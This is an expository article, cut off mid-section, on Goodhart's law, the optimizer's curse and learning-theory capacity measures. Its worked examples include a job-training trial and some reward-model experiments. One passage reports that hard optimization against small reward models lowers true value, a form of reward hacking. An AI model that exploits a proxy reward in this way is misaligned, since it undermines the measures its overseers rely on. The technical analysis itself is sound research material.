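# Hypothesis-Class Capacity as a Measure of Optimization Power in Goodhart Arguments

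## What does it mean to measure optimization by the space searched?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people use it to guide decisions. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, writing that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The best-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." GreaterWrong's *Goodhart's Law*, an index page on a mirror of the discussion forum LessWrong, illustrates it with a Soviet story about a factory that turned to making tiny shoes because its superiors graded it on the number of shoes it made.

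A proxy, the measurable stand-in for a real goal, does little harm while people only record it. The harm comes when they try to optimize it, and is usually said to grow with their effort. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) claims that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much power is directed at optimizing the proxy, and that artificial intelligence makes the matter more pressing because it supplies more of that power. The paper does not specify units for this power. In its basic model, a regulator admits only those states of the world whose proxy score reaches a chosen cut-off, so a higher cut-off means more optimization pressure. But a cut-off of 90 out of 100 might exclude half the candidates or all but one in a million, so the cut-off alone does not show how selective the regulator is.

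Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of when a rule fitted to a sample will work on new cases, offers a candidate for the missing unit of optimization. It measures a search by the *capacity* of the set of options searched, meaning how widely the options can differ in their behaviour on the data. The greater the capacity, the more likely it is that some option scores well by luck.

### Two ways for a proxy to fail

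Garrabrant sorted Goodhart effects into four kinds in a forum post that GreaterWrong dates to 30 December 2017, and the 2018 paper keeps all four. Two of them, regressional and extremal, can arise from selection alone, without anyone tampering with the system or gaming the measure.

In *regressional* Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus random noise. Picking the highest score selects partly for the goal and partly for lucky noise, so the winner's true value is predictably lower than its score. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the Goodhart effects and say it occurs with every inexact measure.

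In *extremal* Goodhart, the measure tracks the goal in ordinary cases but fails in the unusual cases that a hard search reaches. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind exceeds its design tolerance. A measure can also fail because its formula is too simple and omits terms that are negligible in ordinary cases but large in extreme ones.

That last cause is consistent with a theory in which rich sets are the danger, even though the fault here lies in a set of formulas that was too poor. Capacity, as a measure of optimization power, concerns the options that the proxy ranks, not the formulas from which somebody chose the proxy, so a crude proxy and a rich set of options can occur together.

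### Gap, regret and decline

Saying that a proxy "fails" can mean several things, which don't always occur together. An *option* is anything that a search can select, such as a classifier, a policy, a plan or a job candidate. Its *true value* is how good it is by the standard that matters, and its *proxy* is the score that the search maximizes instead. The *proxy gap* is the option's proxy score minus its true value, on a common scale. *Regret* is the true value of the best option in the class (the set being searched) minus the true value of the option selected. A *decline in true value* occurs when a harder search returns an option with lower true value than an easier search would have returned.

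Suppose a modest search returns an option with a proxy score of 60 and a true value of 58, when the best option it could have found has a true value of 59. A harder search covers a larger class, whose best member has a true value of 66, and returns an option with a proxy score of 70. Here are three possibilities for that option's true value.

| Search | Proxy score | True value | Proxy gap | Regret |
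|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 60 | 58 | 2 | 1 |
| Harder, true value rises | 70 | 63 | 7 | 3 |
| Harder, true value stays level | 70 | 58 | 12 | 8 |
| Harder, true value falls | 70 | 50 | 20 | 16 |

The gap widens every time. Where true value rises, the harder search is still preferable, even though it has tripled the regret and more than tripled the gap. Regret went up only because the larger class contained better options that the search missed. A gap can also be harmless. If a scale adds ten points to every option, the gap is always ten, but the scale still ranks the options perfectly.

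Simple models produce each of these outcomes. A rise occurs, for example, when true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and each score is the true value plus normally distributed noise with variance 0.25. An option that scores 1 is then worth 0.8 on average, and an option that scores 3 is worth 2.4. The gap between score and average true value triples from 0.2 to 0.6, while average true value also rises.

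El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out a case in which true value levels off. True values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the noise is exponential, so the chance that it exceeds a given level falls by the same factor with each equal step up. Once the cut-off exceeds 1, no option can clear it without noise. Raising the cut-off further removes the same proportion of good and bad options, so the average true value of those that remain stays the same while their scores keep rising. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a *weak* Goodhart's law, under which further optimization is useless, and use *strong* for cases in which it does harm.

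In a version of Manheim and Garrabrant's "change in regime", the true value can fall as the measured score rises. If the measure equals the goal up to a score of 65 and overstates it by 20 points above that, the option that scores 60 is worth 60, and the option that scores 70 is worth 50.

### Learning as a search for a high score

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a computer fits a rule to examples labeled with the right answers. The examples might be e-mails labeled "spam" or "not spam", and the aim is a rule that labels new e-mails correctly. An engineer first chooses a *hypothesis class*, the set of rules to consider. An algorithm then searches the class for a rule (a *hypothesis*) that does well on the labeled examples.

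Two scores are in play. Write $h$ for a rule, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its right answer and $\ell$ for the loss, a penalty that grows with the error. The score that matters is the average over the whole population $D$ of cases that the rule will meet. The score that the engineer can compute is the average over a sample $S$ of $n$ examples:

$$G(h) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big], \qquad M_S(h) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(h(x_i),y_i).$$

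The minus signs turn penalties into scores, so that higher is better. The algorithm maximizes the training score $M_S$ because nobody has access to the true score $G$. El-Mhamdi and Hoang set up supervised learning this way, as one instance of a measure $M$ used in place of a goal $G$. Their "discrepancy", $M - G$, is the proxy gap.

A rule overfits when it fits the chance features of its sample. For example, if ten points are scattered around a straight line, a line fitted through the middle of them misses most of them slightly but predicts an eleventh point fairly well. A polynomial of degree nine can pass through all ten exactly, provided no two share the same horizontal position, but it may swing far from the line between and beyond them. *Weight Decay*, a section of an online textbook on deep learning, describes more training data as the remedy that always helps. When more data isn't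 available, one can limit the model's capacity, here by lowering the degree of the polynomial.

The translation into Goodhart's terms is short.

| Supervised learning | Proxy optimization |
|---|---|
| hypothesis | option |
| training score | proxy |
| true score | true value |
| hypothesis class | space searched |
| training score minus true score | proxy gap |

Writers differ on whether "overfitting" implies a decline in true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang define it as fitting the training data to the point where this becomes counterproductive, which suggests such a decline. Other writers mean only that the training score has risen above the true score, which can happen while both improve.

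### Where the comparison comes from

The comparison seems to have more than one source. An early statement of it is the forum post *'X is not about Y' is not about psychology*, which GreaterWrong (2017) lists under the user name abramdemski and the date 11 November 2017. The post treats overfitting as one of many kinds of proxy failure and praises the standard remedy, *regularization*, in which the algorithm maximizes the training score minus a penalty for complexity. The post suggests that an equally effective general remedy for Goodhart effects would be very valuable outside machine learning.

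One reader objected that simplicity helps in learning because simple rules catch the prominent patterns, which are likely to recur, whereas Goodhart's law is about agents whose aims differ from the designer's, and these agents may find a simple measure even easier to exploit. A reply in the same discussion put the analogy in terms of capacity. On this account, regularization penalizes a rule according to how far one would have to expand the class under search before considering it. A high score from a small class is better evidence of quality than the same score from a huge class. In the reply's hiring example, one should expect a worse Goodhart effect the more widely an employer has advertised the job.

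It also conceded much of the objection. Applicants who know the criteria can prepare for them, and vague criteria let applicants choose whichever evidence flatters them. Neither effect depends on how many people apply. So even in its first clear form, the proposal was that search size is one of several causes of proxy failure.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, brought the comparison to a wider audience in a 2022 essay. He named a "strong version" of Goodhart's law, under which effective optimization of a proxy eventually leaves the goal worse off than doing nothing would. This is a stricter condition than doing worse than a weaker search. He noted that picking the option with the highest noisy score explains a widening gap between the proxy and the goal, but does not by itself explain a fall in true value. He urged researchers to connect the theory of overfitting mathematically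 to economics and political science, and suggested, half in jest, using learning-theory bounds to calculate how much power trade unions should have.

A toy experiment in his essay shows a problem with measuring capacity by counting parameters, the numbers a model can adjust. He fitted three models to the same ten data points. The model with 4 parameters could not pass through the points and approximated them smoothly. The model with 10 parameters hit every point but swung wildly in between. The model with 10,000 parameters, which should have done worst on a naive count, also hit every point and ran smoothly between them.

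El-Mhamdi and Hoang remark that overfitting can count as an instance of Goodhart's law, and that researchers long considered the problem settled by VC theory. That theory, developed by Vapnik and Chervonenkis, bounds the gap between training and test error in terms of the capacity of the hypothesis class. El-Mhamdi and Hoang add that recent experiments cast doubt on its relevance, since large neural networks often fit their training data perfectly and still predict well. Their own theorems measure selection pressure by the fraction of top-scoring options kept, rather than by capacity. The outcome then depends on how often the noise takes extreme values.

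The table above matches up the terms, but none of this shows that the learning-theory result transfers, because the result also depends on where the proxy's error comes from. In textbook supervised learning, the sample comes from the same population the rule will be applied to, so all of the error is *sampling error*, which shrinks as data accumulate. The Soviet shoe count had *systematic error*, which remains even with unlimited data. Counting more shoes, or counting them more accurately, would not have made the number a better guide to footwear. Many of the famous Goodhart stories depend on systematic error.

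### A trial with 1,000 participants

To distinguish the two kinds of error, suppose an employment agency has a job-training programme and wants a rule for deciding who gets an offer. It runs a trial with 1,000 people and records each person's age, schooling, past earnings and months out of work. It then flips a fair coin for each person to decide whether to offer them the programme, and records their earnings a year later.

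An option is a rule that turns a person's recorded details into "offer" or "no offer". Its true value, ignoring the programme's cost, is what average yearly earnings would be if the agency applied the rule to everyone eligible, far more people than took part in the trial. To compute the proxy, the agency adds up the earnings of the trial participants whose coin flip agreed with the rule, doubles the total because only about half of the flips will agree, and divides by 1,000. For any single rule that the agency fixes before seeing the data, this estimate is right on average and its only error is sampling error.

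The agency still has to decide which rules to consider. It might compare just two rules, "offer to everyone" and "offer to no one". It might consider every rule of the form "offer to people under a certain age", or rules that combine cut-offs on all four details. Or it might allow any rule at all.

If every possible rule is allowed, the best-scoring rule's score can be far above its true value. Suppose earnings in the population would average £21,000 if everyone got an offer and £19,000 if no one did, so that the trial average is about £20,000. If no two participants have identical records, some rule agrees with all 1,000 coin flips. It scores about £40,000, double the trial average, and no other rule can beat it, but that score comes only from matching the coin flips. One such rule offers the programme only to people whose records match those of participants who got an offer, so its true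 value is about £19,000, which is £21,000 below its score. The agency would have done £2,000 a head better by choosing whichever of the two blanket rules scored higher. Dividing by the actual number of matches would prevent this problem, but a rule could then score well by agreeing with the coin only for the participants who happened to earn most.

More participants would help with all of this, unless the agency really cares whether people are still in work ten years later. In that case, first-year earnings could favour the wrong people, however precisely the trial measured those earnings.

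So the same 1,000 records are ample for choosing between two rules and worthless for choosing among all possible rules, and the agency's real choice lies somewhere between. The expected gap grows with the number of options, but the number alone can mislead when many options behave almost identically. Formal capacity measures such as VC dimension and Rademacher complexity account for that overlap. The agency might use them to decide, before anyone looks at the scores, how much to distrust the winning rule. Manheim and Garrabrant's claim requires a similar measure for policies, plans and proxies with systematic errors, and it remains to be shown whether capacity can be that measure.

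## Why does searching more options widen the expected gap?

The employment agency's trial gives an unbiased estimate for any one rule chosen in advance, but its estimate for the winning rule is too high on average, because that rule won partly by luck. Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes a decision maker who pays perhaps $50,000 for a study that estimates the values of several alternatives, when finding their true values might cost millions. Even if the study isn't biased towards any alternative, a decision maker who always chooses the one with the highest estimate will on average get less than estimated. Smith and Winkler call this shortfall disappointment, and it is the same quantity as the proxy gap.

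The proof takes a few lines. Write $G_i$ for the true value of option $i$, $M_i$ for its proxy score and $\xi_i = M_i - G_i$ for the error, and suppose that each error averages zero whatever the true values are. Let $w$ be the winner, the option with the highest score, and let $b$ be the option that is truly best. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, proves the result by comparing these two options, and writing the comparison as an identity gives slightly more:

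$$\underbrace{M_w - G_w}_{\text{proxy gap}} \;=\; \underbrace{G_b - G_w}_{\text{regret}} \;+\; \underbrace{M_w - M_b}_{\text{never negative}} \;+\; \underbrace{M_b - G_b}_{\text{averages zero}}.$$

The last term averages to zero because which option is truly best doesn't depend on the estimates. So the expected gap is at least as large as the expected regret, which is never negative. The expected gap is zero only if the truly best option always gets the top score.

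### How large is the disappointment?

Smith and Winkler start with three alternatives whose true values are all zero. The estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. This average is 0.56 with two alternatives, 1.03 with four, and 1.54 with ten, in units of the estimates' standard deviation.

Equal true values are close to a worst case, because the scores then differ only by luck. Spreading the true values apart reduces the expected disappointment, because the best option wins more often on merit. Smith and Winkler's original figures overstated this reduction because of an error in their simulation. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives new figures for three alternatives worth $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$. At $\Delta = 1$, where neighbouring alternatives differ by one standard deviation of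 the estimates, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22. At $\Delta = 2$ it is still 0.21, even though the decision maker picks the right alternative 92% of the time.

So adding options doesn't always widen the gap. If a fourth option joins three equal ones and is ten standard deviations better, it will be chosen almost every time. Its estimate is unbiased, so the expected gap drops from 0.85 to almost zero. Extra options reliably widen the gap when they are similar to the existing ones.

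The gap also depends on whether the errors are correlated. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for developing an oil field that all rest on one estimate of how much oil there is. If that estimate is wrong, all the scores shift together and no plan is favoured. In their simplest case, two equally good options each get an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so on average the winner looks better than it is. If the errors always agree, the winner's estimate is too high only half the time and the average gap is zero.

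Researchers who evaluate decision rules still face this problem. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 papers on data-driven decision-making published over a decade in *Management Science*, where Smith and Winkler's warning had appeared. All but two estimated a model from data and used that same model to judge how well the learned policy would perform. Bastani and colleagues argue that this makes the estimates too optimistic for the same reason, which they call the winner's curse.

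### How fast can the largest error grow?

The winner's gap is one of the $N$ errors, so it can't exceed the largest of them. An upper bound on the expected largest error therefore also bounds the expected gap.

Such a bound requires some limit on how often large errors occur. The usual condition is that, for some scale $s$ and every $\lambda > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(\lambda \xi_i)\big] \le \exp(\lambda^2 s^2/2).$$

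A mean-zero Gaussian error with standard deviation $s$ meets this condition with equality, and errors with lighter tails, such as bounded ones, meet it for a suitable $s$. Then

$$\exp\!\big(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\max_i \xi_i]\big) \le \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(\lambda \max_i \xi_i)\big] \le \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(\lambda \xi_i)\big] \le N\exp(\lambda^2 s^2/2).$$

The first step holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, so the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials (Jensen's inequality). The second holds because the largest of $N$ positive numbers is at most their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\lambda$ gives

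$$\mathbb{E}[\max_i \xi_i] \le \frac{\ln N}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda s^2}{2},$$

and the right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\ln N}/s$, where it equals

$$s\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

The derivation doesn't assume that the errors are independent, because the sum in the second step is the same however the errors are related. If all $N$ errors are copies of one error, the expected maximum is zero, so the bound is far too high but still holds. If two Gaussian errors always have equal size and opposite sign, their maximum averages $0.80s$, which is more than the $0.56s$ for independent errors but still below the bound of $1.18s$.

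The bound grows very slowly with the number of options, as the square root of its logarithm. It is also fairly tight for independent Gaussian errors with $s = 1$.

| Number of options | Expected largest error | Bound $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

A search ten thousand times larger, from 100 options to a million, doesn't quite double the expected largest error.

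In the employment agency example, suppose that earnings average £20,000 with a standard deviation of £10,000. With 1,000 participants, each rule's score then has a standard error of roughly £800. If the errors are close to Gaussian, the bound on the expected gap is about £940 for two rules, £3,000 for a thousand and £4,200 for a million. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so doubling the size of the trial would let the agency go from a thousand rules to a million without raising the bound. Many of those million rules would agree with one another about nearly every participant, so the real gap would probably be smaller than the bound.

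### A wider gap with a better winner

So far the true values have been fixed. In a large search they usually vary, so more options bring more good ones as well as more lucky errors. Suppose that true values and errors are independent and standard normal. The proxy score is their sum, so it is also normal, with standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41). The expected top score among $N$ options is therefore $\sqrt{2}$ times the expected maximum of $N$ standard normals.

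True value and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores. By symmetry, on average, half of any given score comes from true value and half from error. This gives the following rounded averages.

| | 100 options | 1,000,000 options |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's proxy score | 3.55 | 6.88 |
| Winner's true value | 1.77 | 3.44 |
| Proxy gap | 1.77 | 3.44 |
| True value of the best option | 2.51 | 4.86 |
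| Regret | 0.7 | 1.4 |

The gap and the regret both nearly double, but so does the winner's true value. Anyone who stopped at 100 options to keep the gap small would give up 1.67 units of true value.

Forum discussions of Goodhart's law have made the same point. The LessWrong post *Constructing Goodhart* looks for a simple model in which optimizing a proxy does worse than not optimizing at all, and finds this surprisingly hard. It endorses another user's advice to keep maximizing the proxy as hard as possible if it is the goal plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size. Another post, *Goodhart’s Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment*, uses the optimizer's curse to argue that most plans for aligning AI will fail. One reader objected that people who optimize are disappointed but still get better results on average than people who optimize less, at least under fairly weak assumptions about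 the errors. The reader wasn't sure which assumptions were needed, and the shape of the error distribution matters a great deal.

### From the largest error to regret

There is a guarantee that doesn't depend on the distribution at all. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest absolute error in the class, so that every option's score lies within $\varepsilon$ of its true value. Then

$$G_b - G_w = (G_b - M_b) + (M_b - M_w) + (M_w - G_w) \le \varepsilon + 0 + \varepsilon = 2\varepsilon.$$

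The middle term is at most zero because the winner has the highest score, so the regret is at most twice the largest absolute error in the class. The regret can come very close to this bound. For example, if the best option is worth 10 and scores 7, and the winner is worth 4.1 and scores 7.1, the largest error is 3 and the regret is 5.9.

The same inequality limits how far true value can fall. Suppose a weaker search covers only part of the class. The option it returns is worth no more than the best option in the whole class, so switching to the full search can lower true value by at most $2\varepsilon$.

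The $2\varepsilon$ inequality is loose in the Gaussian example. Among a million options the largest absolute error averages about 5, so the inequality gives a bound on regret of about 10, while the actual average is 1.4. The bound is this large because it covers the worst case, in which the best option is underestimated as much as possible and a poor one is overestimated as much as possible. If errors average zero, the identity behind the optimizer's curse gives a tighter bound: expected regret is at most the expected gap, which is at most $s\sqrt{2\ln N}$. When errors aren't random across options, only the $2\varepsilon$ inequality still applies, though more data may not reduce $\varepsilon$ in that case.

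### What changes when errors have heavy tails?

The square-root-of-log rate depends on very large errors being extremely rare. Under a *power law* they are much less rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use errors of at least $\eta$ whose density falls off as $x^{-\beta}$, so that the chance of an error above $x$ is $(\eta/x)^{\beta-1}$. For such errors $\mathbb{E}[\exp(\lambda\xi)]$ is infinite and the proof of the bound fails at once. (These errors don't average zero, but subtracting their mean from every score would leave the ranking unchanged.)

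Setting the chance equal to $1/N$ shows how large the biggest of $N$ errors will typically be:

$$x = \eta\,N^{1/(\beta-1)}.$$

With $\beta = 3.5$, the largest error is about $6.3\eta$ for 100 options and $251\eta$ for a million. Going from 100 options to a million therefore multiplies this error by about 40, while the largest Gaussian error less than doubles.

Growth in the largest error isn't by itself bad for the winner's true value. The effect depends on whether a high cut-off still favours good options over bad ones. To clear a cut-off of 5, an option worth 1 needs an error of at least 4, while an option worth 0 needs an error of at least 5. The better option's advantage therefore depends on how much rarer errors of at least 5 are than errors of at least 4. The table shows how many times likelier the better option is to clear the cut-off.

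| Error distribution | Cut-off 2 | Cut-off 5 | Cut-off 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 7 | 110 | 40,000 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law, $\beta = 3.5$, $\eta = 1$ | 5.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

With Gaussian errors, raising the cut-off keeps improving how well selection separates options with high true value from those with low true value. With exponential errors, raising it further makes no difference, which is why true value levelled off in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's weak case. With power-law errors, the separation gets worse as the cut-off rises, because an error of 11 is almost as likely as an error of 10, and at very high cut-offs selection barely depends on true value.

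El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove what happens as the selected fraction shrinks, assuming that the error is independent of the goal. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation between goal and measure among the selected options tends to zero, but extremely slowly, and the average goal keeps rising. When the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors follow a power law with $\beta > 3$, the correlation among the top options turns negative. In their numerical illustration, the standard deviation of the error is only 1/256 of the goal's, and the correlation between goal and measure across all options is above 0.9999. Yet the average goal of the selected options rises at first, then falls sharply to where it would have been with no selection.

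They also consider a goal with a power-law tail. If the error's tail is thinner than the goal's, the measure becomes an almost perfect guide to the goal among the top options. If the error's tail is thicker, the correlation among the top options again becomes negative, though perhaps only after very severe selection. In one of their examples, it became negative only when the cut-off let through about one option in four million.

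*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two more general results about the average true value of options whose score exceeds a cut-off, as the cut-off rises without limit. Both assume that error and true value are independent and that true value has a finite mean.

- True value falls back to its unselected average if the errors are *subexponential* and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail. Subexponential means that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it. The chance of a true value above $t$ must also shrink faster than the chance of an error above $t$, by a factor of more than $t$.
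- True value grows without limit if it has no upper bound and the errors have very light tails, in the sense that the chance of exceeding $t+1$ becomes a vanishing fraction of the chance of exceeding $t$. Gaussian errors qualify.

Kwa and colleagues call the first outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", although the selected options are then only as bad, on average, as options taken at random. Their average can't be lower than that when the noise is independent of an option's value, because a better option needs less noise to clear any given cut-off and so is at least as likely to be selected as a worse one. *Constructing Goodhart* is therefore right that independent noise never makes optimizing worse than not optimizing. But the advice to maximize as hard as possible is wrong for heavy-tailed noise, where a moderate cut-off does better than an extreme one.

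True value can fall below average only if the errors depend on it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of true value, but has a thicker tail where true value is lower. Selecting harder then drives the average true value of the selected options towards minus infinity, because the worst options are the most likely to have a very large positive error.

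Even Gaussian errors can stop true value from growing with the proxy score if their variance differs between options. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true values are standard normal, and the error has variance 4 for options worth between $-1$ and 1 and is zero for the rest. To score 10, an accurately measured option must be ten standard deviations above the mean, while a middling option needs an error of only about five standard deviations. Nearly all the top scorers are therefore middling. Kwa and colleagues say their average true value approaches 0 as the score rises. A direct calculation gives 1, because middling options near the top of the range need less error to reach a high score. Either way, true value stops growing because the proxy is *more* accurate for the best options than for the mediocre ones.

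Kwa and colleagues tested whether real proxies have heavy-tailed errors by looking at reward models, which score a language model's answers as a stand-in for human approval. The reward model Starling 7B-alpha scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. A search for token sequences with high scores reached only 2.24, against 0.33 for ordinary output. These results suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, because the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts and the models were small even for 2024. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found in 2023 that optimizing hard against small reward models lowers true value. Kwa and colleagues think this most likely happens because errors and true value are statistically dependent.

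### Can shrinkage remove the gap?

Smith and Winkler propose correcting for the optimizer's curse by treating each estimate as a noisy measurement and combining it with a *prior*, a probability distribution for the true values before anyone sees the estimates. Bayes' rule then gives each option's expected true value in light of all the estimates, and the decision maker chooses the option with the highest. The method is called shrinkage because it usually pulls high estimates down towards the prior mean.

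If the prior and the assumed error distribution are right, replacing each option's score with its expected true value given all the scores makes expected disappointment zero for any number of options. The choice depends only on the scores, so the adjusted score of the chosen option is also right on average. In the Gaussian example, the correct adjustment is to halve every score. The score of the winner among a million options falls from 6.88 to 3.44, its average true value.

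Halving every score doesn't change their order, though, so the decision maker picks the same option, with the same regret of 1.4. The only difference is that they now have a more accurate estimate of its value.

Shrinkage can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post that recommends Smith and Winkler's method, gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is known to hold exactly 50 coins. The labels on the other nine are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The box marked 60 looks best, but each of the nine held 45 coins, fewer than the box with the exact count.

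The labels contain enough information to avoid the mistake. The nine noisy labels have a mean of 48.6 and a variance of 71.5, and the dice alone would produce a variance of 66.5. So only about 7% of the spread can come from real differences between the boxes. Keeping only that share of the 60's distance from the mean gives an estimate of about 49.4, just below the certain 50. Estimating the prior from the whole set of scores is a simple form of *hierarchical* modelling. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as did an article by the blogger a year later.

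A wider search also can't lower expected true value for a Bayesian decision maker with the right prior, even if the errors have heavy tails, because such a decision maker can recognize when to ignore the extra options. With heavy-tailed errors, an option's expected value may fall as its score becomes implausibly high, and the decision maker would then pass over the top scorer for an option with a more believable score.

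All this depends on having the right prior, and Ben-Haim objects to the method by asking where these probability distributions are supposed to come from. *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* goes further, arguing that without perfect information, correcting for the curse only moves the distortion into the correction.

The Gaussian example tests that claim. Suppose the analyst believes the error variance is 0.5 when it is 1, and so multiplies scores by two-thirds instead of one-half. The winner among a million options then has an adjusted score of 4.59 and a true value of 3.44. The gap of 1.15 is a third of the uncorrected gap, so the correction removes most of the distortion rather than just moving it around. But with 100 options, the remaining gap is only 0.59. If the mistake about the noise stays fixed, the remaining gap widens as the search gets larger, in proportion to the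 uncorrected gap.

The shrinkage formula in this example doesn't contain $N$, so someone who knows how true values and errors are distributed can correct the winner's score without knowing how many options were searched. The bound $s\sqrt{2\ln N}$ requires the number of options and the scale of the errors, but no prior. The employment agency can easily count its million targeting rules, but a believable prior over them would have to describe how much their effects vary and how the effects of similar rules vary together.

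If the agency only wants an unbiased estimate of how well its winning rule performs, it can set aside some of the trial records before the search begins and score the winner on those. The new score is unbiased however many rules the agency compared. But setting records aside leaves fewer for choosing the rule, and if the new score shows that the winner is mediocre, the agency still has to find a better one.

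## How do VC dimension and Rademacher complexity count overlapping options?

The bound $s\sqrt{2\ln N}$ on the expected proxy gap depends only on the scale of the errors and the number of options $N$, so it is the same however similar the options are. Suppose 20 of the agency's 1,000 participants are aged 40. The rules "offer to people under 40" and "offer to people under 41" disagree only about those 20 people, so the errors in their scores are nearly the same. If the rules are equally good and the agency picks whichever scores higher, the winner's score will be too high by only about 0.1 standard errors on average, compared with 0.56 if the errors were independent.

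Counting options fails for an infinite class because the bound becomes infinite. For example, an age cut-off can fall at any moment of a person's life, so there are infinitely many cut-off rules. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) proves its bound for finite classes by adding up the chance that each option has a large error. This sum counts the same chance event once for every option it affects.

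### Patterns instead of options

Write $h(x) = +1$ if the rule $h$ offers the programme to a person with record $x$, and $h(x) = -1$ if it doesn't. On a sample of $n$ people, each rule gives a *pattern* of $n$ answers, and two rules with the same pattern always get the same score. Even an infinite class has at most $2^n$ patterns, and it may have far fewer. The *growth function* of a class $H$ is the largest number of patterns that its members produce on any $n$ inputs:

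$$\Pi_H(n) = \max_{x_1,\dots,x_n}\big|\{(h(x_1),\dots,h(x_n)) : h\in H\}\big|.$$

A class *shatters* a set of inputs if its members produce every possible pattern on that set. The *VC dimension* is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinity if there is no largest. The class needs to shatter only one set of that size.

Age cut-offs, rules of the form "offer to people under a certain age", have VC dimension 1. A cut-off can include or exclude any one person, but it can't include the older of two people and leave out the younger. *Classification Under Misspecification* (2020) uses the same argument for slabs, the regions within some distance of a central plane, since any slab that contains the farther of two points also contains the nearer. On 1,000 people of different ages, the infinitely many cut-offs produce only 1,001 patterns of who is included.

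The number of parameters is no better a guide to capacity than the number of options. Consider the class of rules that answer $+1$ when $\sin(wx)$ is positive and $-1$ otherwise, where $w$ is the only parameter. This class shatters the inputs 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. For example, $w = 101\pi$ gives the pattern $+,-,+$, because the values of $wx$ are $10.1\pi$, $1.01\pi$ and $0.101\pi$, and their sines are positive, negative and positive. In general, we can get any pattern by starting with $w = \pi$ and adding $10^i\pi$ for each input $10^{-i}$ that should get a $-1$. This works for any number of inputs of the form $10^{-i}$, so the class has infinite VC dimension with a single parameter.

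Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, use the sine family to show how sensitive the VC dimension can be to small changes. They take a neural network with one parameter and a small VC dimension, and add a sine wave of arbitrarily small amplitude to the function each unit computes. The VC dimension becomes infinite, although the units' outputs hardly change.

### The Sauer–Shelah lemma

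A class with VC dimension $d$ can't produce every pattern on more than $d$ people, but one might expect that it could still produce nearly all of them. The Sauer–Shelah lemma rules this out. For $n \ge d$,

$$\Pi_H(n) \;\le\; \sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{n}{i} \;\le\; \left(\frac{en}{d}\right)^{d}.$$

With $d = 10$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the expression on the right is about $2\times10^{24}$, while the number of possible patterns is about $10^{301}$.

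The proof shows that a class never produces more patterns on a sample than there are subsets of the sample that it shatters, counting the empty subset. This is easy to check for one person. To go from $n-1$ people to $n$, set one person aside. Let $A$ be the set of patterns that the class produces on the others, and let $B$ be the set of patterns in $A$ that occur with both answers for the person set aside. The class produces $|A| + |B|$ patterns on all $n$ people. If the claim holds for $n-1$ people, $A$ shatters at least $|A|$ subsets of them and $B$ shatters at least $|B|$. Whenever $B$ shatters a subset, the full class also shatters that subset with the extra person added. So the class shatters at least $|A| + |B|$ different subsets. No shattered subset has more than $d$ members, so the number of patterns is at most the number of subsets with at most $d$ members, which is the sum in the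 lemma.

So the number of patterns either doubles with every extra person, however large the sample, or eventually grows no faster than a power of $n$. Vapnik and Chervonenkis linked VC dimension to uniform convergence in 1971 (Sterkenburg, 2023, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*). Von Luxburg and Schölkopf state that a search that picks the best-scoring rule leads, as data accumulate, to a rule as good as the best in the class, whatever the population, if and only if the VC dimension is finite.

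### Matching coin flips

The growth function merges rules that agree about everyone in the sample, but it counts two rules that differ about one person as fully separate. *Rademacher complexity* measures overlap more finely. Toss a fair coin for each of the $n$ people, record the results as $\sigma_i = +1$ or $-1$, and look for the rule that matches the coins best. The *empirical* Rademacher complexity of the class on this sample is the average best match over all possible tosses:

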